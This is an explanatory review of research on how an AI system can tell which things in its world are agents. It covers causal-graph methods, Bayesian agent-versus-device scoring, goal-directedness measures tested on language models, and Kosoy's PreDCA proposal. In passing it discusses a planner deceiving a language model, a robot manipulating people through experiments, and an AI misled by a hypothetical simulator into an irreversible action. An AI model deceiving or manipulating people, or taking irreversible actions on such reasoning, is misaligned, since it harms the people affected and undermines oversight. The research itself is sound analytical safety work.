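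Whether that is true depends on how developers build the user model. If they fit it to past users' clicks, its predictions reflect how those users reacted to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predicted clicks would change, and the system would learn a different policy. Because the system adapts to how its recommendations influence people, Kenton and colleagues interpret it as influencing them in a goal-directed way. The original diagram looks the same however developers build the model, but the mechanised graph shows the difference as an arrow from the mechanism for people's reactions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an incentive check on an ordinary diagram is reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of its non-decision variables.

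Another diagram describes a learning system whose actions a human can override. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt drew the system's policy as a decision, with an arrow leading into it from the human's modification. This could suggest that the system sees each override before it acts. In the mechanised version, the policy adapts to how overrides work in general, but each decision depends only on the current state.

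The method also clarifies the actor-critic system, in which the actor picks actions and the critic estimates their reward. If the experimenter changes how actions affect the environment but holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor doesn't adapt, because it responds only to the critic's scores. An experimenter who ran only this test would therefore conclude that the actor was not an agent. The critic does adapt to the environment, and when it is free to change its scores, the actor changes its actions in response.

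### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

A thermostat is harder to classify than a rock. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. An installed thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is too cold, making the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the new device, they would have built a different thermostat. The researchers therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

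They treat AI systems trained by trial and error in the same way. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. Once training ends, the policy no longer learns, and they generally do not count the policy itself as an agent. They find this result useful because it shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. Discussing the work, co-author Tom Everitt extended the idea to reflexes. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he sees it as reflecting a decision by evolution.

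If the test included the creation process, a planner that needs agent tags would tag far too many things as agents. Engineers would also have designed door hinges, chairs and pipe valves differently for a different world, so all of these would count as agents along with their designers. The rock would too, if a plumber had chosen it to fit the pipe. A planner that avoids influencing agents needs to know which things can respond to its actions now, and the designers of an old thermostat made their decision long ago.

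Leaving the creation process out of the graph may not solve this problem. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. If the graph includes all three, the method labels the blueprint as a decision and the correct reading as a utility. If the modeller omits the blueprint, the method labels the thermometer as a decision, because the thermometer would have been different if people measured temperature on another scale, and nothing else in the graph can account for this. Kenton and colleagues find this label reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer, but a robot that relied on it would tag the thermometer as an agent.

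### Systems that adapt within a conversation

Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about trained policies fits a system that reacts only to what is in front of it. It less clearly fits a language model, whose behaviour can change a great deal during a conversation even though its parameters usually stay fixed. Suppose a language model controls a robot, and someone tells it that a carpenter has rehung the door to open inwards. The robot then pulls the door instead of pushing it.

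Whether the robot's policy has changed depends on what "policy" covers. If the policy is the complete rule that turns everything the model has read into an action, it has not changed, and the remark about the carpenter is another observation. If the policy is the way the robot behaves at this door for the rest of the conversation, it has changed because pushing now has a different effect. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that develops Kenton and colleagues' approach, discusses the same question about people. If a person's memory is an object-level variable, the person's policy may hardly change as they learn, because it already includes how to use new memories.

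On that reading, a person would be nearly as frozen as a trained policy. But Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people adapt when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and they note that an experimenter can tell people about the change. By the same standard, the robot that pulls the door should count as an agent, at least for changes it can understand and act on. Everitt, who described his thoughts on the subject as half-developed, has suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves and do not merely inherit agency from their design, training or evolution. His example was humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A model that adapts without further training meets much the same condition.

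Later work supports counting this kind of adaptation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns Kenton and colleagues' definition into a matter of degree. Under its definition, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't adapt. Language models adapt to context without changing their parameters, some robotic grippers update their parameters, and people can also change how they learn. This scale is more useful than a yes or no answer, but the paper places systems on it by argument and doesn't supply an experiment for placing a new one.

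*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes such systems differently, defining an agent as having a policy generator, a part that produces courses of action from goals, observations and memory. A system that keeps track of context across conversations and changes its approach in response to feedback qualifies, but a program that applies a fixed policy does not. Under this definition, the language model's fixed parameters are part of the generator, and the robot's new way of opening the door is a generated policy.

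A planner that treated every system with fixed parameters as a device would not tag a language model it was negotiating with as an agent, so LCDT would not stop the planner from deceiving that model.

### Which variables are mechanisms

The disagreement over language models is part of a broader objection. The method requires someone to divide the variables into mechanisms and object-level variables, but Kenton and colleagues do not say what makes something a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that this division can determine the result. In its example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or right and moves towards it. A modeller can treat the cheese's position as something the mouse observes or as a mechanism to which the mouse's decision rule adapts. The causal structure is the same, but the method finds an agent only in the version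 with mechanisms. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both this paper and *Discovering Agents*.

Ryan Carey, who has worked with Everitt on incentive diagrams, raised a similar objection in the comments on a summary by Kenton and colleagues. He argued that to apply the definition to a physical system, we would need to know what counts as a policy and which of its causes represent the influence of the system's actions. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the paper was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than as a practical way to identify them.

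Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division. He replied that an appendix to the paper shows how to get a natural one when the same situation occurs repeatedly. The example is a program that repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines and receives a payout. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Draw two rounds, each with a choice and a payout, and add the mechanisms. These are the program's rule for choosing in each round and the payout probabilities of the machines.
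2. Draw arrows from the first round's choice and payout to the program's rule in the second round, because the program learns from what happened.
3. Remove the first round's choice and payout from the graph. The path from the payout probabilities through the first payout to the second rule becomes a direct arrow.
4. Merge the two rounds, so that each kind of mechanism appears once.

The resulting graph has an arrow from the payout probabilities to the program's rule. This arrow is terminal because nothing lies downstream of the payout, so the method labels the choice as a decision and the payout as a utility. In this setting, mechanisms persist across rounds, while object-level variables take a new value in each round.

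This answer works well for a learning program that plays the same game thousands of times. It is less helpful for a robot that meets a stranger at a door once, because nobody has said which other events count as rounds of the same game. The language model's rule adapts between rounds if each attempt to open the door counts as a round, but it is fixed if each conversation counts as a round and the model keeps no memory between conversations.

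Ånestrand, with Everitt as one of his supervisors, developed the idea in the appendix into a general framework for learning systems. In this framework, an agent's rule counts as a mechanism once it has settled to a constant value. A person who keeps changing their mind would be hard to model as an agent because they would not pursue any goal consistently. But a rule can settle without optimising anything, so settling is not enough to identify an agent.

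The framework also depends on how the modeller chooses to divide the variables. Ånestrand considers a system with two learning agents. If the modeller treats one learner's rule as an object-level variable, the analysis may include outcomes in which only the other learner settles down and counts as an agent. He concludes that finding every possible set of agents would require trying every division of the variables.

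### Whether the graph contains what the agent wants

The method can label only variables already in the graph, and MacDermott and colleagues object that it assumes some of these variables represent utilities. They prefer to treat a utility as a hypothesis about what a system wants, which an observer adds to the graph to predict the system's behaviour.

Leaving the utility out of the graph often does little harm to the tags. Suppose the person at the door wants it open to let air in, but the graph has no variable for fresh air. If an experimenter changes the handle so that turning it locks the door, the person stops turning it. The person would respond the same way even if the robot no longer cared about the door, so the method labels the state of the door as the person's utility. That label is wrong about what the person wants, but the method still correctly identifies the person's choice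 as a decision.

The method cannot detect a decision if the graph contains no effect that matters to the person. Suppose the person turns the handle only to test a new glove, and the graph contains the door but not the glove. No change to the door would affect what they do, so the method would leave their choice untagged.

### Running the experiments

Kenton and colleagues require a clear procedure for measuring and changing every variable and every mechanism. This is feasible in software, where experiments can be easy to run, but the method may need many of them. In the comments, Zachary Kenton roughly estimated that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, which matches the number of pairs to test. But for each pair, the basic algorithm may also have to try every combination of values for the remaining variables. With twelve yes-or-no variables, that is up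 to 1,024 combinations per pair. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient algorithms exist, but they rely on further assumptions. Everitt regarded practical algorithms as almost irrelevant because he thought the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts.

MacDermott and colleagues consider the method theoretical and their own easier to apply, but they acknowledge that interventions have an advantage. In familiar conditions, a system may appear to pursue one goal when it is really pursuing another that produces the same behaviour. Changing the conditions can distinguish the two goals, whereas their own measure describes behaviour only in the conditions where they observe it.

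Running these experiments on people would often be impractical or wrong. The robot would have to change what a stranger's actions do, let the stranger learn about the change, and watch for a response. It would be manipulating people, which it should not do, to find out whether they were people. Kenton and colleagues also use thought experiments to check diagrams, and they suggest learning to discover agents from observation alone as one possible extension.

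The robot could instead run the experiments inside its world model, by simulating what the person would do if turning the handle locked the door. The simulation is useful only if the model already predicts how people adapt to changes they have rarely encountered. A model that has learned that people turn handles to open doors might predict that the person will keep turning this one, and the robot would not tag the person as an agent.

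Some methods for learning causal models make this error more likely because they assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. This assumption works well for physical laws. For example, the relationship between altitude and air temperature is the same in different countries, even if their altitudes differ. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for agents, whose rules change when the consequences of their actions change. A world model built on this assumption would leave out the arrows that Kenton and colleagues use to find agents.

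## Testing for agents by how well a goal predicts behaviour

A robot that shouldn't experiment on strangers can still look for agents by watching them. If assuming that a person wants to get through a door predicts their movements better than any simple stimulus-response rule, that is evidence for tagging the person as an agent. Several researchers have turned this version of Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation.

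### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description maps inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description gives a goal, and the observer works out which actions would serve it.

They illustrate the contrast with examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics predicts it better. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" describes what it does very briefly, even when it reacts to the board without searching ahead. Kenton and colleagues generally wouldn't count this trained network as an agent, so a planner could tag the same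 opponent differently depending on which approach it used.

The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal to consider, so the method averages over many. M_d is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the devices under consideration and weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. M_g is the same average over agents with different goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

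P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Each agent takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and mistakenly takes some other action with probability ε. The observer averages over the possible values of ε.

For example, suppose something crosses a room in four steps, with four possible directions at each step. The observer considers four equally likely goals (the door, the window, a chair and a radiator) and, for simplicity, fixes ε at 0.1. Each step is the single best one for reaching the door and a wrong one for the other three goals. M_g is then almost exactly ¼ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.164.

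The device model predicts each step from what is in front of the system and which way it last moved. It starts without the device's rule and learns from each step. If the room is so cluttered that these circumstances differ at every step, the model can't use earlier steps to predict later ones, and M_d is (¼)⁴ = 0.0039. The probability of an agent is then 0.164 / (0.164 + 0.0039), or 0.98.

If the path is a straight line across an empty floor, the circumstances are the same at each step. The device model gives the first step a probability of 1/4 and the next three 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7, because each step in the same direction makes another more likely. M_d rises to 0.029 and the probability of an agent falls to 0.85. So a winding path that keeps serving one goal is better evidence of an agent than a straight one.

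### The triangle and the balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The scores in the table are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
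| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The gap in the second row amounts to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route in the third row also counts as the work of an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach.

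In the fifth row, where the goal changes, assuming a single fixed goal gave an agent score of 92.1, so a device would have scored better. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent switch goals at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), which improved the score to 30.3. Allowing for switches worsens the score only slightly when none occur. People often abandon one errand for another, so a robot that assumed fixed goals could fail to recognise many of them as agents.

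The random path shows a weakness of having only two categories. The method gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, but "device" here means little more than "not heading for a balloon". Guessing each direction with equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than both descriptions.

The method also takes the boundary of the system as given. In these tests, the experimenter could make the triangle follow any chosen path, so any goal behind the path was the experimenter's. Chris Leong, commenting on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay about Dennett's view, described a metal ball that looks like an agent because a magnet controls it. A robot using this method would tag the ball as an agent and might never look for whoever was holding the magnet.

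### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which works on ordinary causal graphs. It measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a variable by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a system may pursue it well or badly. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level, so as to assume as little as possible about the system beyond its competence. For a single decision, this policy chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the policy picks the best option more reliably.

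The observer then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the real one:

MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | inputs to D) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the maximally random policies, the sum runs over the system's decisions D, and *n* is the number of options at each decision. The expectation is over the system's actual behaviour. The last term subtracts the score of a blind guess.

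Suppose a mouse must go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it always goes to the cheese, the best π′ predicts its move with certainty and scores log₂ 1 = 0. A blind guess scores log₂ ½ = −1, so MEG is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If the mouse moves at random, nothing predicts its move better than a blind guess, and MEG is zero. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, MEG is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1, or about 0.28 bits. MEG is also 1 bit for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, since the cheese's location predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

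Doubling every utility leaves MEG unchanged, and MEG is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. An observer who doesn't know the utility function can search a set of candidates and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if all of a system's influence on a distant result runs through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as highly for the intermediate state as for the result. An observer may therefore not need to wait for the final outcome. For example, if the only way to the street is through the door, a robot can find evidence of a goal in how the person deals with the door.

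MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal square while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. In one experiment, they made a good policy steadily worse by mixing in more wrong moves. For the true reward, MEG was 2.4 when the policy erred 10% of the time, 0.2 at 50%, and almost zero beyond that. When they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, MEG fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then close to zero.

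The difference between 2.4 and 26.1 is large for the same policy. This is probably because MEG is based on a model in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas these policies were as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a clumsy agent can get a low score for its actual goal. The model of mistakes in *Agents and Devices* would fit this agent better, but would fit a careful person worse.

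The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. As the goal grew, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies succeed. When the network searched for the utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained this better than the true reward did. Mistaking the narrower goal for the true one could mislead a robot meant to help the agent get what it wants.

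### Tests on language models

To apply such measures to a language model, researchers must choose which outcomes to test as its possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards performing exactly the actions it performs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal very little.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measure how goal-directed a policy is by comparing two probabilities. The measure is the ratio of the probability of getting the policy by picking a random reward and solving for it to the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. They trained classifiers to estimate this ratio in 10,000 small random environments and found that the most informative feature was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies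 rated as more goal-directed tended to keep moving and keep more states within reach.

They then fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from one random token in each sequence, and others from every token. A classifier given the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. It placed models that learned from ten tokens per sequence between the two. The classifier can therefore detect how sparse the training signal was. Xu and Rivera link sparse rewards to far-sighted policies, but a model that learned from one token per sequence need not have a far-sighted goal.

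Measures like MEG also confuse lack of ability with lack of a goal. A person who wants the door open but can't work the latch may look as aimless as someone who doesn't care. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this criticism of MEG, although Everitt also helped to develop it. They define goal-directedness as how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

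GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower but can only measure the blocks imprecisely. If random towers average 14 cm, full use of the model's measuring skill would give an average of 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm, then its GD is 2/3. Everitt and colleagues worked out what each model's abilities would allow by testing each skill separately and simulating a system that used those skills fully.

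Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in early 2025 on tasks with three to five blocks. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. They often took too few measurements to learn the blocks' heights properly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. The method suits systems that have been told what to do, but a robot watching a stranger usually knows neither the stranger's goal nor their abilities.

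*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests capability first, then changes the environment. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that were steps towards other goals, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. An observer predicting its behaviour from its assigned goal alone would do worse whenever such a cue was present.

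### What a single choice can show

A system can do the best thing by chance. A mouse that moves at random reaches the cheese half the time, and an observer who saw only one run would give any mouse a full bit of MEG, because a run towards the cheese fits a perfect cheese-seeker and a run away from it fits a perfect cheese-avoider. Repeated runs solve this problem, since a random mouse has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the cheese ten times in a row. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and larger problems allow more evidence.

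A harder problem is that a goal can't shorten the description of a single binary choice. "It wants the cheese" is no simpler than "it goes to the side where the cheese is", whereas for AlphaGo one goal replaces a long list of numbers.

Repetition doesn't solve this problem, because MEG compares the goal with a blind guess and not with the best device description. Consider a motorised door that opens exactly when someone is in front of it. For a utility function that rewards opening for people and staying shut otherwise, the motor scores one bit per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. Over a thousand decisions its total is a thousand bits, even though it follows a two-line rule. MacDermott and colleagues prefer a gradual measure of goal-directedness to a yes-or-no definition of agency, so they could accept that the motor is slightly goal-directed. But a planner that must decide whether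 to tag the motor as an agent can't rely on a minimum number of bits. The comparison in *Agents and Devices* handles the door better, because a reactive rule would predict its behaviour about as well as a goal would. That puts the door near the borderline, along with the thermostat.

### How much the prior decides

The probability of an agent depends on what the observer thought likely beforehand. Suppose the observer in the cluttered room had considered 1,000 equally likely goals instead of four, and the door was still the only one that fitted the steps. For the same four steps, M_g would be 0.9⁴/1,000 = 0.00066, and the probability of an agent would be 0.14 instead of 0.98. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

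More evidence can often overcome the difference. After eight steps of the same kind, the observer with 1,000 goals would give a probability of 0.97. But this depends on which devices the observer considers. In the most general version, the devices are all possible computer programs, with shorter programs getting more weight. Some of these programs consist of a planner and a goal, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by writing out the planner, which adds a fixed length to the description. The odds in favour of an agent therefore can't rise above a fixed limit, however much the observer sees.

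Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time as well as length. This creates the opposite problem, since their method doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, and everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by giving agents a lower prior weight, for example by counting the length of each goal's description twice. This may work, but the behaviour doesn't determine how much lower the weight should be.

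Scientists disagree in similar ways. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) gives the example of a slime mould that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist can model it as a set of feedback loops, while a developmental biologist sees a goal-directed system made of smaller ones. Hallgren argues that each field chooses the model that helps with its own predictions. The designer of a planner could likewise choose a prior that suits the planner's purpose. For LCDT, missing a person is usually worse than labelling a motor as an agent, so it would make sense for the prior to favour agents.

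### Every system can pass as an agent

The prior matters even more if the observer places no limits on what a system might believe or want. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) assume that an observer knows exactly how a system would respond to any series of inputs, and ask which beliefs and goals would make that behaviour optimal. The beliefs can be false, and the goal is always to make some success event happen at least once.

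They show that every system has at least one such interpretation. It may be trivial, since any behaviour is optimal for a goal that the system can't affect. But every deterministic system also has an interpretation in which its actual behaviour is the only optimal one. In this interpretation, the system "believes" that it would lose all chance of success if it ever acted differently. A door hinge, for example, would "believe" that it can only achieve its goal by swinging exactly as it does.

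McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They also show that random behaviour is never uniquely optimal when a system has unlimited abilities, because if a mixture of behaviours is optimal, each behaviour in the mixture is too. Limited memory can change this. In a classic puzzle, an absent-minded driver has to take the second exit but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, while turning off with probability ½ at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time.

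Several interpretations can fit the same sensible human behaviour. Suppose a person rings a doorbell that they can't hear, and thinks there is a 90% chance that it worked. If it did, someone is already coming, so knocking matters only if the bell is broken. The person knocks in case it is, and an observer could conclude that they are certain the bell is broken. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can always interpret an optimal system as if, after each step, it had updated its beliefs on the assumption that it had not yet succeeded. An interpretation that uses ordinary updating fits the person's behaviour at the door equally well.

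McGregor and colleagues call their result a kind of "no-go theorem" and a challenge for the approach in *Agents and Devices*. In the second paper, they question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

The theorem rules out calling something an agent just because some goal explains what it does. It is less of a problem for a test that compares explanations. Orseau and colleagues considered four goals in a known environment, and the odd belief attributed to the hinge was not among the options. In a wider search, a penalty for complexity would make that belief score worse, because stating it requires describing everything the hinge does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by considering utility functions over outcomes and leaving out the system's own actions. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't rank interpretations, and that the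 kind of belief attributed to the hinge would rarely help to explain anything. They suspect that limits on what a system can compute may provide a standard for ranking them. Until someone works that out, the comparison depends on the observer's choice of goals, beliefs and priors.

### From past behaviour to new situations

In a comment on jbkjr's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that an interpretation can fit everything a system has done and still fail to predict what it does next. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe are about situations nobody has observed yet. If "agent" just means that the intentional stance has predicted a system well so far, Shah saw no reason to expect it to keep doing so in those situations. He thought such a prediction would need other support, such as knowledge of how the system works inside or what its training tends to produce.

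jbkjr replied that an observer can demand an interpretation that also works in new situations. Building one would require assumptions about the system's internal workings, but these would add to the intentional stance without replacing it as an account of what people mean by "agent". Shah agreed. So the two of them ended up accepting that the stance can define agency but can't by itself justify predictions about unfamiliar conditions.

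*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) formalises this limit under generous assumptions. The observer knows that the system is an agent and what it is trying to maximise, and has seen the results of every available action. The agent also has a correct model of what its actions do in the conditions observed so far.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. In the observed population, treatment A gives a good outcome 60% of the time and treatment B 40%, so the system prefers A. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree perfectly with all the existing data but disagree about these new patients:

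| World model | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B | What the system would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | A |
| Second | 40% | 80% | B |

Nobody can tell from the system's past behaviour which model it has, so nobody can tell what it will prescribe.

Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out a choice. In the simplest case, the observer can rule out B if two probabilities from the old data add up to more than 1: the probability that a patient given A has the relevant blood pressure and a good outcome, and the probability that a patient given B has that blood pressure and a bad outcome. In the example they are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.6. If almost all the earlier patients had already had that blood pressure, they might be 0.8 and 0.5, and the observer could be sure that the system would not choose B. Past behaviour is therefore a good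 guide only when the new conditions were already common.

A robot deciding whether to tag a stranger knows much less than this observer. Suppose a doorman has opened the door for every visitor all morning. So far he has behaved just like a motor with a sensor, and a short description of that device predicts his behaviour perfectly. The robot may therefore leave him untagged, because it has seen no evidence that he, unlike the motor, would also respond to a false shout of "fire".

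## Identifying an AI's creators: the PreDCA proposal

An AI built to serve its makers has to search its whole world model for agents and identify which ones made it. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way to do this called PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". A precursor is an agent that could have stopped the AI from existing. The AI finds its precursors, works out which of them are human, and infers from their behaviour what they want. According to the overview *PreDCA*, the AI should then pick policies that maximise the user's utility function. Because the AI receives no reward signal, it cannot tamper with one.

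PreDCA is a mathematical specification, and nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

### Which programs the universe runs

Most theories of ideal AI state each hypothesis about the world as a prediction of the AI's own observations. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, argue that this leads to strange conclusions. If someone throws a towel over the AI's camera, every pixel goes black. This is a simple event in terms of pixels, so the hypothesis that physics changes whenever all the pixels are black is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics, and the AI has to take it seriously. Such an AI also can't reason about its own origins or represent its creators as creators, because its hypotheses cover nothing before its first observation.

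Infra-Bayesian physicalism, their alternative, describes the universe from outside. Each hypothesis combines beliefs about the physical world with beliefs about the outputs of computer programs. An agent is a program that computes a policy. In the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told host Daniel Filan that a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different.

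Whether the universe runs a program can be a matter of degree. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, a lamp has a 90% chance of being on if a certain program outputs 0, and a 30% chance if it outputs 1. The two predictions overlap by 0.3 (lamp on) + 0.1 (lamp off) = 0.4, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory lets a hypothesis contain a set of probability distributions, so the AI can leave a program's output completely open while it compares the possibilities.

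The test gives only a lower bound on which programs are running. A hypothesis can establish that a program is running but can't definitely rule one out because, as Kosoy and Appel explain, a closer look at the universe might always reveal small features that depend on further programs. This is a difficulty for a planner that needs to determine whether a room is empty.

On the other hand, treating agents as programs avoids some of the boundary problems described earlier. If two identical robots run the same program, there is no need to decide whether they are one agent or two. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined, since a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors. But a person's program still needs inputs and outputs, which could be either light and muscle movements or signals at the edge of the brain. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*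 (2023), Kosoy hopes the mathematics will settle this, but says she doesn't know how it would work out for humans.

### Scoring a program's goal-directedness

The next step is to decide which of the running programs are agents. Kosoy and Appel measure how hard it would be to do as well as the program by chance:

g(G) = −log₂ Pr_{π∼ξ} [ U(π) ≥ U(G\*) ]

Here G\* is the policy that program G follows, U(π) is the expected utility of policy π under a candidate goal, and ξ is a baseline distribution over policies.

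Suppose someone walks through a building with ten junctions, turning left or right at each, so there are 1,024 possible routes. If all routes are equally likely under the baseline, and only 4 reach the street at least as quickly as the one taken (including that one), the score is −log₂(4/1,024) = 8 bits.

The goal "take exactly this route" scores the full 10 bits for any route, so Kosoy weighs the score against the length of the goal's description. In her tentative formula for inferring what an agent wants, the weight of each goal is proportional to 2^(g − K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the goal. The lengths in this table are made up for illustration.

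| Candidate goal | Routes that do at least as well | Score | Description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the street quickly | 4 | 8 bits | 5 bits | 3 |
| Take exactly this irregular route | 1 | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| Keep moving | 1,024 | 0 bits | 3 bits | −3 |

If these were the only candidates, reaching the street would get about 88% of the weight.

The choice of baseline matters greatly. Suppose a simple device turns left at every junction. With an even baseline, the goal "always turn left" scores 10 bits and might take only 3 bits to describe, so the device looks more like an agent than the person does. A related problem arises with people. If someone makes more binary choices in a lifetime than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the goal "do whatever this brain does" would fit them better than any ordinary goal.

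Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies, which deals with both cases. If "always turn left" has a probability of 1/8 under this baseline, it scores only 3 bits, which the description cancels out. The comparison then resembles the Bayesian scoring of agents against devices, since the baseline already includes simple devices.

The measure also has a similar weakness. Kosoy's 2023 version takes the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as the agent at a goal, then subtracts the lengths of the goal and the agent's prior beliefs. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that some very capable agents might get low scores, because a program that searches through every possible plan can be extremely short, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Kosoy agreed and said this version was a toy model. A realistic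 one would have to count computing time as well as length.

### The precursor test

Let G be the AI and H another agent in the universe. Under a given hypothesis, H is a precursor of G if H could have followed some policy that would have prevented G's program from ever running. The person who switched the AI on is a precursor, because they could have left it off.

PreDCA looks for agents that could have affected the AI, whereas LCDT looks for agents that the AI can influence, so the two can classify the same person differently. For example, a child born after the AI was switched on may be easy for it to manipulate, but is not a precursor because the child could not have prevented the AI from existing. The AI would look after the child only to the extent that the AI's precursors want it to.

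The test requires only that an agent could have prevented the AI from existing, so many agents that never intended to create anything pass it. The programmer's parents could have decided not to have children, and a cat could have chewed through the power cable. A company could have withdrawn the funding, and if its decision-making scores well enough as a program with a goal, the company is a precursor along with its staff. Evolution could have produced no engineers, but it is less clear that evolution is a program with observations and actions, or that it would do well at some simple goal.

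The test can miss an AI's creator if the AI is too sure who made it. If a hypothesis implies with certainty that H built G, then supposing that H didn't build G contradicts the hypothesis, and the calculation has no usable result. Kosoy suggests also running the test on slightly vaguer versions of each hypothesis that leave the AI's creation uncertain.

The test also can't detect an agent whose existence depends on what the AI does. This is useful, because otherwise the AI could build an agent that is easy to please and serve that agent instead.

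### Discarding hypotheses with strange precursors

The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe, and each has its own list of precursors. Kosoy uses these lists to protect the AI from an attack that Kosoy and Appel describe. A superintelligent agent in a hypothetical universe could run simulations of the AI's surroundings, designed so that being in a simulation would explain the AI's observations more simply than being in the real world. An AI that believed it was in such a simulation might take an irreversible action because it expected a reward from the simulator, even if no simulator existed.

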